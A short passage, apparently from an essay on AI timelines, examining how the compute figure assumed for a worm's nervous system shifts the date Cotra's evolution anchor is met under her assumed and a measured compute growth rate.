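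Faster growth also makes the worm's figure matter less. If the evolution anchor were the true requirement, raising the worm from 1e4 to 3e6 FLOP/s would delay the date when it is met by 4.5 years at Cotra's growth rate, but by only 2.4 years at the measured rate. Modeling the worm's neurons as Hodgkin-Huxley neurons would delay it by about 8 years at Cotra's rate and 4.5 at the measured rate, if growth continued at the same pace for that long.
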